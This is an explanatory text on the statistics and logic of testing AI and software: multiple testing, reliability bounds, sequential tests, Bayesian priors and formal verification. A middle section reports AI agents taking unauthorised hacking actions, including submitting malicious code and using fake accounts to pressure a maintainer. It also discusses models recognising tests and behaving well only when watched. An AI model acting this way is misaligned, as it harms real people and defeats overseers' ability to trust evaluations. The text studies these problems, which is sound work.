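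The difference can be dramatic. Suppose drug 3 had lowered blood pressure by 11.0 points on average, almost as much as drug 1. The second p-value would then be 0.617:

| Claim | Method | p-values 0.007 and 0.028 | p-values 0.007 and 0.617 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 differs from both | Belief Hoare logic: the smaller | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Drug 1 differs from both | Intersection-union: the larger | 0.028 | 0.617 |
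| Drug 1 differs from at least one | Belief Hoare logic: the sum | 0.035 | 0.624 |
| Drug 1 differs from at least one | Usual Bonferroni: twice the smaller | 0.014 | 0.014 |

In the last column, the logic permits the belief, at a level of 0.007, that drug 1 differs from both other drugs, even though there is almost no evidence that it differs from drug 3.

Kawamoto and colleagues prove that their logic is *sound*, meaning that every derivable judgement is valid in their model. Soundness doesn't rule out the mistake, because the model uses the wrong null hypothesis for joint claims. But the logic lets a tester replace a p-value bound with a larger one, so a careful tester can always report the larger p-value.

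For claims of the form "at least one", the logic is more conservative than necessary. Kawamoto and colleagues describe their rule as Bonferroni's method, but they add the observed p-values, while the usual version multiplies the smallest by the number of tests. Adding them is safe, but one uninformative test can obscure a strong result from another.

### Twenty tests and one success

Suppose a developer compares a new version of a coding assistant with the old one on 20 independent sets of tasks, using a test at the 5% level for each. If the two versions are equally good at everything, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. A developer who reports only that difference, say an effect on database tasks with a p-value of 0.03, misleads readers. Multiplying the p-value by 20 to correct for the 20 tests gives 0.6, which is no evidence of a difference.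 To keep the overall risk of a false positive below 5%, the developer should require a p-value of 0.0025 or less in each test.

Belief Hoare logic exposes this kind of selective reporting by keeping a history. Each test adds one to a counter that the program can't read or change. Kawamoto and colleagues analyse a program that runs two tests and reports only the smaller p-value:

1. If the reported number is a genuine p-value, the tester has a statistical belief at that level, based on one of the two tests alone.
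2. By definition, such a belief requires that no other test has run, unless the tester already knew that the claim was true or that the data were unsuitable.
3. The history contains two tests, so the tester has no such belief.

The tester may conclude only that at least one of the two claims is true, at a level equal to the sum of the p-values.

The history covers only the tests in the program. If the developer runs 20 comparisons, deletes 19 and writes a program for the remaining one, the program will look fine. Its precondition that no test has run before is false, but the logic can't detect this. Readers need outside evidence, such as a list of planned tests that the developer published in advance.

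Counting every test in the history can also be too strict. If a hospital tests its delivery robot and then its drug fridge, the second test cancels the statistical belief about the robot, because more than one test has now run. The hospital can avoid this by treating the two as separate investigations. Statisticians have long disagreed about which tests belong together, and the logic leaves that choice to the user.

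Kawamoto and colleagues worked out their examples by hand. *StatWhy* (2024) describes a later tool that uses the logic to check testing programs written in OCaml.

### When the test doesn't resemble use

The remaining possibility is that the data didn't meet the test's requirements. For AI systems, the requirement most likely to fail is that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose a customer service assistant gets 20 of 1,000 English test questions wrong. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%. If 30% of the questions in use are in Spanish, and the assistant gets 12% of those wrong, its overall error rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%.

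Testing with a million English questions would make this worse, because the interval would narrow around 2% and the tester would be even more confident of the wrong figure. A larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct for sampling from the wrong population. Kawamoto and colleagues accept that requirements such as sampling from the right population remain assumptions, which somebody has to check outside the logic.

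### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also cause a mismatch between test and use by behaving differently when it recognises a test. This worry became more pressing after an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs of a test of hacking skills with open internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action in 9 of 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

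Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less, but more often said they were being tested.

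This pattern has two possible explanations. Newer models may be better behaved, or they may be better at recognising tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which it is, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. An invented example shows how recognition alone could produce the pattern. Suppose two models both attack in 20% of runs when they think the target is real and in 2% when they suspect a test:

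| | Suspects a test | Attack rate in tests | Attack rate in use, if it never suspects a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | in 40% of runs | 12.8% | 20% |
| Newer model | in 90% of runs | 3.8% | 20% |

The newer model looks much safer in tests but is just as dangerous in use.

Mythos 5 does not fit this example well. It treated its belief that the targets were simulated as a reason to attack, so suspecting a test might make such a model behave worse in tests than in use. But telling the model that the target was real didn't reduce the attacks, as it should have if the belief had been driving them, so the belief may have been more of an excuse than a cause. A tester who doesn't know whether recognizing a test makes a model behave better or worse can't correct for the effect.

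Anthropic ran a separate simulation based on four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It found that the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm less often than the models in those incidents, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. This is encouraging if the models can tell a simulation from the real world. In the original incidents, however, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from the result.

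Counting only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In April 2026, UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research and found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted it unprompted. It also found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use. The testers therefore can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test, though the findings don't prove that they did.

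Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model says it is in a simulation. One reason they give, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, is that some models also say this in real use. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because a model that would misbehave in real use might also behave well if it suspected it was being tested.

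### Is high probability enough?

Suppose a test has met all its requirements and, together with the background information, makes a claim 99% probable. On the *threshold view*, one may believe a claim if the evidence makes it probable enough, and 99% might well be enough.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg raised a problem for this view that is now called the *lottery paradox*. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. The threshold view therefore permits one to believe, of each ticket, that it will lose. If one may also combine these beliefs, one may believe that every ticket will lose, which is false.

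A long safety report raises a milder form of the problem. If it makes 100 independent claims about an AI system, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. Defenders of the threshold view usually respond that one may believe each claim without believing all of them together. This is sensible advice for readers of long reports, who should expect a mistake somewhere. But people routinely combine their beliefs to draw conclusions, and they would now have to track how the uncertainty accumulates as they do so.

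Martin Smith, another philosopher, argues that high probability is the wrong standard. In one of his examples, a computer chooses its background colour at random when it starts, with one chance in a million of red and otherwise blue. One person knows this but hasn't seen the screen, and another looks at the screen and sees blue. Eyesight may well be wrong more often than once in a million times, but Smith thinks that only the person who looked is entitled to believe outright that the screen is blue. If that person is wrong, there must be an explanation, such as odd lighting or a hallucination, whereas chance alone is enough to explain why the person relying on the odds is wrong.

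Smith calls this kind of evidence *normic support*. Evidence supports a claim in this sense if the claim being false despite the evidence would need more explanation than the claim being true. This avoids the lottery paradox. A winning ticket needs no special explanation, so the odds alone permit the belief that a given ticket will very probably lose, but not the belief that it will lose. If a body of evidence gives normic support to each of several claims, it also supports their conjunction.

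Applied to statistical belief, Smith's view treats the alternatives to A very differently from ordinary statistics. An unlucky sample needs no explanation, so even a tiny p-value doesn't give A normic support. Data that fail the test's requirements usually do need an explanation, such as a clerk copying the wrong file, so a tester who saw no sign of trouble could set that possibility aside. Testers can no longer safely do this with language models. Many of these models can recognise tests, so it would hardly be surprising if one behaved well only when tested.

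One objection to normic support is that it ignores how risks add up. Suppose a robot has 100 independent sensors, each correct 99% of the time, and every wrong reading has a cause such as a loose wire. Each reading then has normic support, and so does the claim that all 100 are correct, although there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. Smith accepts this consequence because he doesn't think justified belief depends on keeping the risk of error low, but that view is hard for an engineer to accept when deciding whether to switch the robot on.

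Another objection is that the standard is too strict. According to statistical physics, there is a minute chance that an ice cube in hot tea won't melt, just because the molecules happen to collide in an unusual pattern. If chance is a sufficient explanation, nobody is entitled to believe that the ice will melt. Smith's defenders could reply that such an event would be so astonishing that it would need an explanation beyond chance. But then a sufficiently improbable event needs explaining just because it is improbable, so the standard depends partly on probability after all.

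It can also be unclear whether a failure needs explaining. When a classifier misreads a picture, its developers may trace the error to blur, or they may find nothing unusual about the picture. A user who doesn't know which kind of error to expect can't tell whether the classifier's outputs have normic support.

A hospital can use a robot without settling this dispute, because reliance doesn't require outright belief. If the robot has a 0.99 chance of delivering a dose of insulin, the hospital can send the dose without believing outright that it will arrive, and keep a spare vial on the ward.

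## How many tests a reliability claim needs

Suppose the hospital wants evidence that its robot goes to the wrong ward on fewer than one trip in a thousand. Ten faultless trips show almost nothing, and a short calculation gives the number that would be enough. Let p be the failure probability that the hospital wants to rule out. If trips are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability that n trips all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The hospital needs enough trips to make this 5% or less:

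(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. With p = 0.001, the exact answer is 2,995 trips without a failure.

The 95% describes the method, as it does for a confidence interval. Software whose failure probability is higher than claimed has at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains.

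The test often rejects good systems. A robot that fails on one trip in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trips without a failure. The test rejects even a robot ten times better than required about a quarter of the time. A tester can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test, such as about 4,740 trips with at most one failure, or 6,300 with at most two. The tester has to set this plan in advance, because extending the test only after seeing a failure gives bad systems a second chance to pass.

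Developers usually respond to a failure by fixing the fault and restarting the count of failure-free tests from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recall an argument by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Their example is a claim that the software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. If every failure probability is equally plausible before testing, the claim needs 4,602 tasks without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one of them fails.

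### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require that no catastrophic failure of a piece of equipment be expected during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Regulators usually express this as a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013, *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*). Under the formula, supporting that claim takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years.

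Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also examines two apparent shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, the testing time ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years.

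The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a program. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

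Even a better experiment couldn't establish that versions fail independently. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If every failure probability is considered equally plausible before testing, then after n successes in n trials, the probability of another n successes is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely more than one half when n is large. A perfect record therefore supports only about an even chance that the system will run as long again without failing, and the aviation requirement covers a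 much longer period than any test can.

Both arguments are about what testing can demonstrate. An aircraft's software may well be as reliable as the rules require, but no feasible number of test flights could show it.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. Stronger claims need much more driving:

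| Claim about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if there are no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 500 years |

By then, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars to be safe by test-driving them before release.

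Google's project became Waymo, whose robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%.

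An outside study also found the cars safer than human drivers, by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) looked at about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers', with 81% fewer injury crashes. The crash rate varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The institute could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, since companies have to report crashes but not mileage.

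Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but that doesn't settle the question about deaths. The 275-million-mile requirement applies only if nobody dies, and Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported a fatal crash in San Francisco in which a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo can hardly have been to blame, but the human benchmark also includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. At the 2013 rate, human driving would have led to only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, too few for a useful comparison, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to make one.

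Injury crashes are much more frequent, so the evidence about them is strong. But most of it comes from cars that were already carrying passengers, so somebody had to permit the service on other grounds first.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a comment that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Both have changed for Waymo, which pools the miles from many software releases because separate totals would be too small to show much. Its comparison also covers only surface streets. In November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo said that these incidents caused no collisions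 or injuries, so they would not have shown up in its crash rates. The ban is consistent with the good record on city streets because that record does not cover freeway construction zones.

### Deciding as the runs come in

*Statistical model checking* applies this kind of testing to logical formulas. It checks a formula using sample runs of the system, whereas a program that checks a formula of PRTL* calculates probabilities from a complete model. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed the method in 2002, using a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

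Take the requirement that, with probability at least 0.95, the robot delivers a dose within 30 minutes. In the notation of temporal logic, this is

P<sub>≥0.95</sub> (F<sup>≤30</sup> delivered).

The part in brackets is true or false of each run, and the test concerns how often it is true. It works like this:

1. The hospital chooses one success rate that is clearly good enough, say 0.97, and one that is clearly too low, say 0.93. It needs this gap because no practical number of runs could separate a rate of 0.95 from one of 0.9499.
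2. It chooses two error rates, here 5% each. One is the risk of rejecting a robot whose success rate is 0.97 or better, and the other is the risk of accepting a robot whose rate is 0.93 or worse.
3. After each run, the program updates a ratio: the probability of the results so far if the success rate is 0.93, divided by their probability if it is 0.97. The ratio starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 0.93/0.97, or about 0.96, and a failure multiplies it by 0.07/0.03, or about 2.3.
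4. The program accepts the robot if the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it if the ratio rises to 19. Otherwise it asks for another run.

The limits of 1/19 and 19 come from the 5% error rates, since 0.95/0.05 = 19. A robot that never fails passes after 70 runs, and each failure adds about 20 to the number of successes it needs. A robot that fails its first four runs is rejected. If the true success rate is 0.97 or 0.93, the test takes fewer than 200 runs on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 310.

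Wald designed this test for checking the results after every run, which ordinary 95% intervals do not allow for. If the robot's true rate lies between 0.93 and 0.97, the test may give either verdict, so the hospital should set the lower figure at a rate it would accept.

The method uses only the record of each run, so the tester doesn't need access to the system's code. A hospital could test a robot whose software is secret, or an AI agent built on a language model, against a formula such as "with probability at least 0.99, the agent deletes no file during the task without asking first". In 2004 Koushik Sen, Mahesh Viswanathan and Gul Agha adapted the idea to systems that the tester can't run on demand. Their method measures how strongly the existing logs support the formula.

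Finite runs cannot confirm some requirements, such as "the robot never enters the operating theatre", which has no time limit. The runs must also be independent, with the same probabilities each time, and this assumption fails if the agent remembers earlier tasks. The sequential test does little to reduce the number of runs needed to accept a very reliable system. Accepting a failure probability of 0.0001 over one of 0.001, with 5% error rates, takes at least 3,270 runs, even if none fails.

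### Assuming the worst prior

Bayesian methods can use evidence from outside the tests, but they need a prior, which describes how plausible each failure probability was before testing. The usual choice for people who claim no prior knowledge is the uniform prior, which is also the starting point for the Beta distributions behind trust scores. This is a strange way to represent ignorance, because it assigns a probability of one half to the system failing more often than it succeeds, and few engineers would believe that of software they were about to certify.

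In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor needs to state only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors will fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. An early version appeared in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues.

The difference can be large. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the claim about the next 46 tasks needs 4,602 failure-free tasks with the uniform prior. It needs 46,861 if the assessor says only how likely the failure probability is to be below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, or higher, and gives each range the same probability as the uniform prior does. The uniform prior spreads the probability in the highest range evenly up to 1, so a few successes rule out most of that range. The least favourable prior puts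 all of that probability at a failure probability of about 0.00024, which is high enough to cast doubt on the claim but low enough that a system could complete thousands of tests without failing.

After one failure, the total rises to 52,320 tasks. If the middle range extends beyond about 0.0002, one failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad defend such results by saying that they show how little the assessor's stated beliefs can support. This defence is fair, but an assessor with good reasons for a more detailed prior should state them, because the method uses only the beliefs that are stated.

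Which prior is least favourable also depends on the claim, because the worst prior for one prediction may be generous for another. A prior that puts almost all its probability on the system failing every time is pessimistic about the first test, but a single success rules out that possibility and leaves only the optimistic alternatives.

### Evidence that there are no faults

Logical evidence can enter this calculation as a prior probability that the software has no faults that would violate the safety requirements in its intended use. Such software never fails in that use, however long it runs. Strigini and Povyakalo show that if this probability is the assessor's only stated belief, the least favourable prior allows only two values for the failure probability, 0 and a particular value q.

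Suppose the assessor gives a probability of 0.9 to there being no faults, and the software then passes 3,000 trials. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it fails on the next trial is

0.1 × q × (1 − q)<sup>3000</sup> / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)<sup>3000</sup>).

The answer depends on q:

| Failure probability if there are faults (q) | Chance of passing 3,000 trials with faults | Chance of failure on the next trial |
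|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.0000055 |
| 0.00035 | 35% | 0.000013 |
| 0.00001 | 97% | 0.00000097 |

A large q would almost certainly have caused a failure in the trials, and a small q adds little to the chance of failure on the next one. The worst case is in between, at a q of about 0.00035, so the chance of failure on the next trial is at most about 0.000013. The uniform prior gives a chance of 1/3,002, or about 0.00033, which is 25 times as high.

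The worst case depends heavily on the prior probability of no faults. If that probability is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the worst case is 0.000093. If it is 0.1, the worst case is 0.00037, slightly worse than with the uniform prior. If it is 0, there is no useful limit, because an assessor who rules nothing out in advance can always suppose that the software passed its tests by luck.

Assigning a prior probability to the absence of faults helps most with long predictions. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a safety system in a fleet of cars that has run for a year without failure. If the prior probability of no faults is 0.5, the chance of another year without failure is more than 80%, even in the worst case. With the uniform prior, it is only about 50%. The chance of no failure never falls below the prior probability of no faults, however long the period predicted.

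A high probability that software is faultless isn't enough by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software that has a 90% chance of being faultless but would fail on one flight in a hundred if it were faulty. Few passengers would accept this. A moderate amount of testing can rule out such a high failure rate, so each kind of evidence makes up for the weaknesses of the other.

### What could justify the 0.9

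One of the two arguments Strigini and Povyakalo suggest is based on the developer's record. If the same team has used the same process on a series of similar products, and all of them were faultless, the next one probably will be too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop this approach in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. As a rough guide, if every success rate for the process is equally plausible beforehand, then after eight faultless products in a row, the probability that the ninth is faultless is 0.9.

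The other argument relies on how well the checks, which may include a mathematical proof, find faults. Suppose products of this kind contain two faults on average before checking, and the checks catch 95% of faults, leaving an average of 0.1. If faults occur independently, the probability that none remains is e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.90.

Both arguments depend on knowing which past products were faultless, which nobody can know for certain. Years of operation without trouble show only that any remaining faults rarely matter. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore allow the assessor to replace "no faults" with a failure probability very close to zero, which makes the prediction slightly worse. The new product may also differ from the old ones in some important way, and this problem is harder to deal with. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*,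 proposed experiments to test the theory that following a certification standard justifies this kind of confidence.

A single relevant failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the software has a fault. If the assessor's only prior belief was a probability that the software has no faults, the worst-case prediction after one failure is that it will almost certainly fail again.

The approach therefore suits small programs with precise requirements, such as the interlock that keeps a robot's drug drawer shut until a nurse enters a code. It doesn't suit language models, because developers know that their models make mistakes. The probability that a model has no faults is 0, so there is no belief in its faultlessness to combine with 3,000 correct answers. A small program that checks the model's actions before they take effect is a better candidate.

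### Rare failures of language models

It is easier to run many tests on a language model than on an aircraft. Showing that a model fails on fewer than one request in a million takes about three million failure-free tests, which a computer can run. That may be too few for a popular model, because at 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 100 failures daily.

These tests also depend on detecting failures correctly. If one answer in a million is a real failure, an automated grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. If the grader misses failures, a test with no recorded failures is much weaker evidence of reliability than the formula suggests.

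*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests needed by choosing inputs that are likely to cause failures and then correcting the estimate for that choice. Suppose a pharmacy assistant misreads a certain abbreviation 1% of the time, and the abbreviation occurs in one request in 10,000, so that misreading it causes a failure in one request in a million. In 10,000 ordinary tests, the abbreviation would appear about once, and the tester would probably never see it misread. If half of the 10,000 tests contain the abbreviation, the tester should see about 50 errors, and can multiply the 1% error rate by the abbreviation's frequency to get the overall rate of one in a million.

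Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods of this kind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They used language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated the probability of outputs that occur between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They gave each method 65,536 runs of the model and checked the estimates against about four billion random samples. Importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both worked better than counting occurrences. These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody could check estimates for a large model in the same way at such low probabilities.

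In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a different method on larger models. A model's answers to the same request vary, so each request has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, even if none appears in the test. They estimate this probability for each request in a small sample. The highest probability rises in a regular way as the sample grows, so they can use the top values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

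As an invented example, let L be the negative natural logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer to any request in a sample, so that a smaller L means a greater risk. Suppose L is 12 for a sample of 100 requests and 9 for a sample of 1,000. If L keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in sample size, it will be about 3.8 for a million requests. The highest probability then rises from about 0.0001 in the sample of 1,000 to about 0.02. A developer who saw no harmful answers in the small test would learn that some user will probably find a request that produces one about 2% of the time.

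In their experiments, such forecasts could predict harmful behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts by the model to gain power. This makes much better use of a small test than counting failures that never occur. But the forecast assumes that the pattern continues and that future requests resemble the sample. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains a secret phrase, the ordinary requests in the sample may not reveal it. The failure-free formula has the same limitation, since 2,995 successes without the phrase are no evidence of how the model behaves with it.

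## What a proof establishes, and whether a reasoner can trust its own proofs

A proof can cover inputs that no tester would think to try. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, given a model of the system and its surroundings. Suppose a program should return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, each stored in 64 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible pairs, far too many to test, but a proof needs only two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the program returns a; otherwise, it returns b. Either way, the result is at least as large as both numbers.

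A proof that a program meets its specification can be correct even when the specification is too weak. Suppose a program should return the larger of two 64-bit numbers, but its specification only requires the result to be at least as large as both. A program that always returns the largest number that fits in 64 bits meets this specification too. The specification should also require the result to be one of the two numbers. Even then, the proof assumes that the processor compares numbers correctly.

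### A verified kernel

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. That is about 435 lines of code per person-year.

The main theorem is that the C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. This rules out many common kinds of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. For some configurations, further proofs extend the result to the machine code and show that the kernel stops applications from changing or learning each other's data without permission. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed the proof for AArch64 processors that applications cannot learn each other's data without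 permission.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. The proofs also don't cover timing channels, through which a program might infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

The seL4 project reports finding no functional defects in the verified code since it finished the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, it has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. A record like this could help justify a high prior probability that verified software has no faults. The project still runs hundreds of tests for every change, partly to check that the specification describes what the developers intended.

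A hospital could use seL4 to separate the program that locks a robot's drug drawer from the one that draws its map. A bug in the map program then couldn't alter the lock program's data unless the engineers had given the map program permission to change it. But the lock program could still have a bug that opens the drawer in a corridor.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that covers much more code with a much weaker specification. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to write proofs about 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing *fuzz tests*, programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes.

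EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 of these test programs. The proofs show that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The model assumes a single-threaded program with all its code built in, running with a fixed amount of memory on Linux and a RISC-V processor.

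The work took a few weeks. It produced about 180 million lines of proof, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof checker Rocq checked the proofs, so accepting them doesn't require trusting Claude.

The two sets of proofs exclude different failures:

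| Failure | seL4 kernel | Library test programs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error in the verified code | excluded | excluded |
| Wrong result without a crash | excluded, if it departs from the specification | possible, unless an assertion catches it |
| Compiler bug | excluded where a proof covers the machine code | excluded in the RISC-V version, possible in versions for other processors |
| Interference between threads | possible in multicore versions, which are unverified | possible |
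| Hardware fault | possible | possible |
| Bug in an application that uses the code | possible | possible |

An image library that turned every photograph blue could therefore pass all its no-crash proofs.

The trusted parts can be a small share of a project and still cause failures. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-written proofs of security properties for the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People can review that many lines, but an error in them could undermine the proofs. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave users wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal supporting layer.

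### Proving the right thing

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger part of the difficulty. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, which describes the original seL4 result, warns that a proof establishes exactly what somebody stated, which may not be what they meant.

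*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise some of the company's code. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run doesn't show that the code is now correct. A model that chooses both the specification and the proof may prove something that nobody needed.

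Tests can help check a specification. In the same project as the library proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, along with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. Because the new interpreter was proved to follow the description, this agreement is evidence that the description matches the real language.

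"Trustworthy" has no standard specification. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples of the problem, including the British Highway Code's rule that drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. People can interpret this rule on the road, but a machine needs distances and speeds, and the right ones depend on the traffic.

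People writing specifications also leave out what seems obvious. A program asked to design a controller that keeps a warehouse robot from ever hitting a wall may report that no such controller exists, because the specification doesn't say that walls stay still. Requirements can also conflict. An autonomous car in a crowded market square is safest if it waits until the way is clear, but it may wait all day. Creeping forward lets it make progress but adds some risk, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

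Language models are even harder to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification needs a detailed model of the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

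### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless propose to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Their argument is that testing can miss dangerous behaviour, especially if a system recognises tests or an adversary searches for weaknesses. A *guaranteed safe* system has three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
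- a *safety specification*, which describes the acceptable effects; and
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

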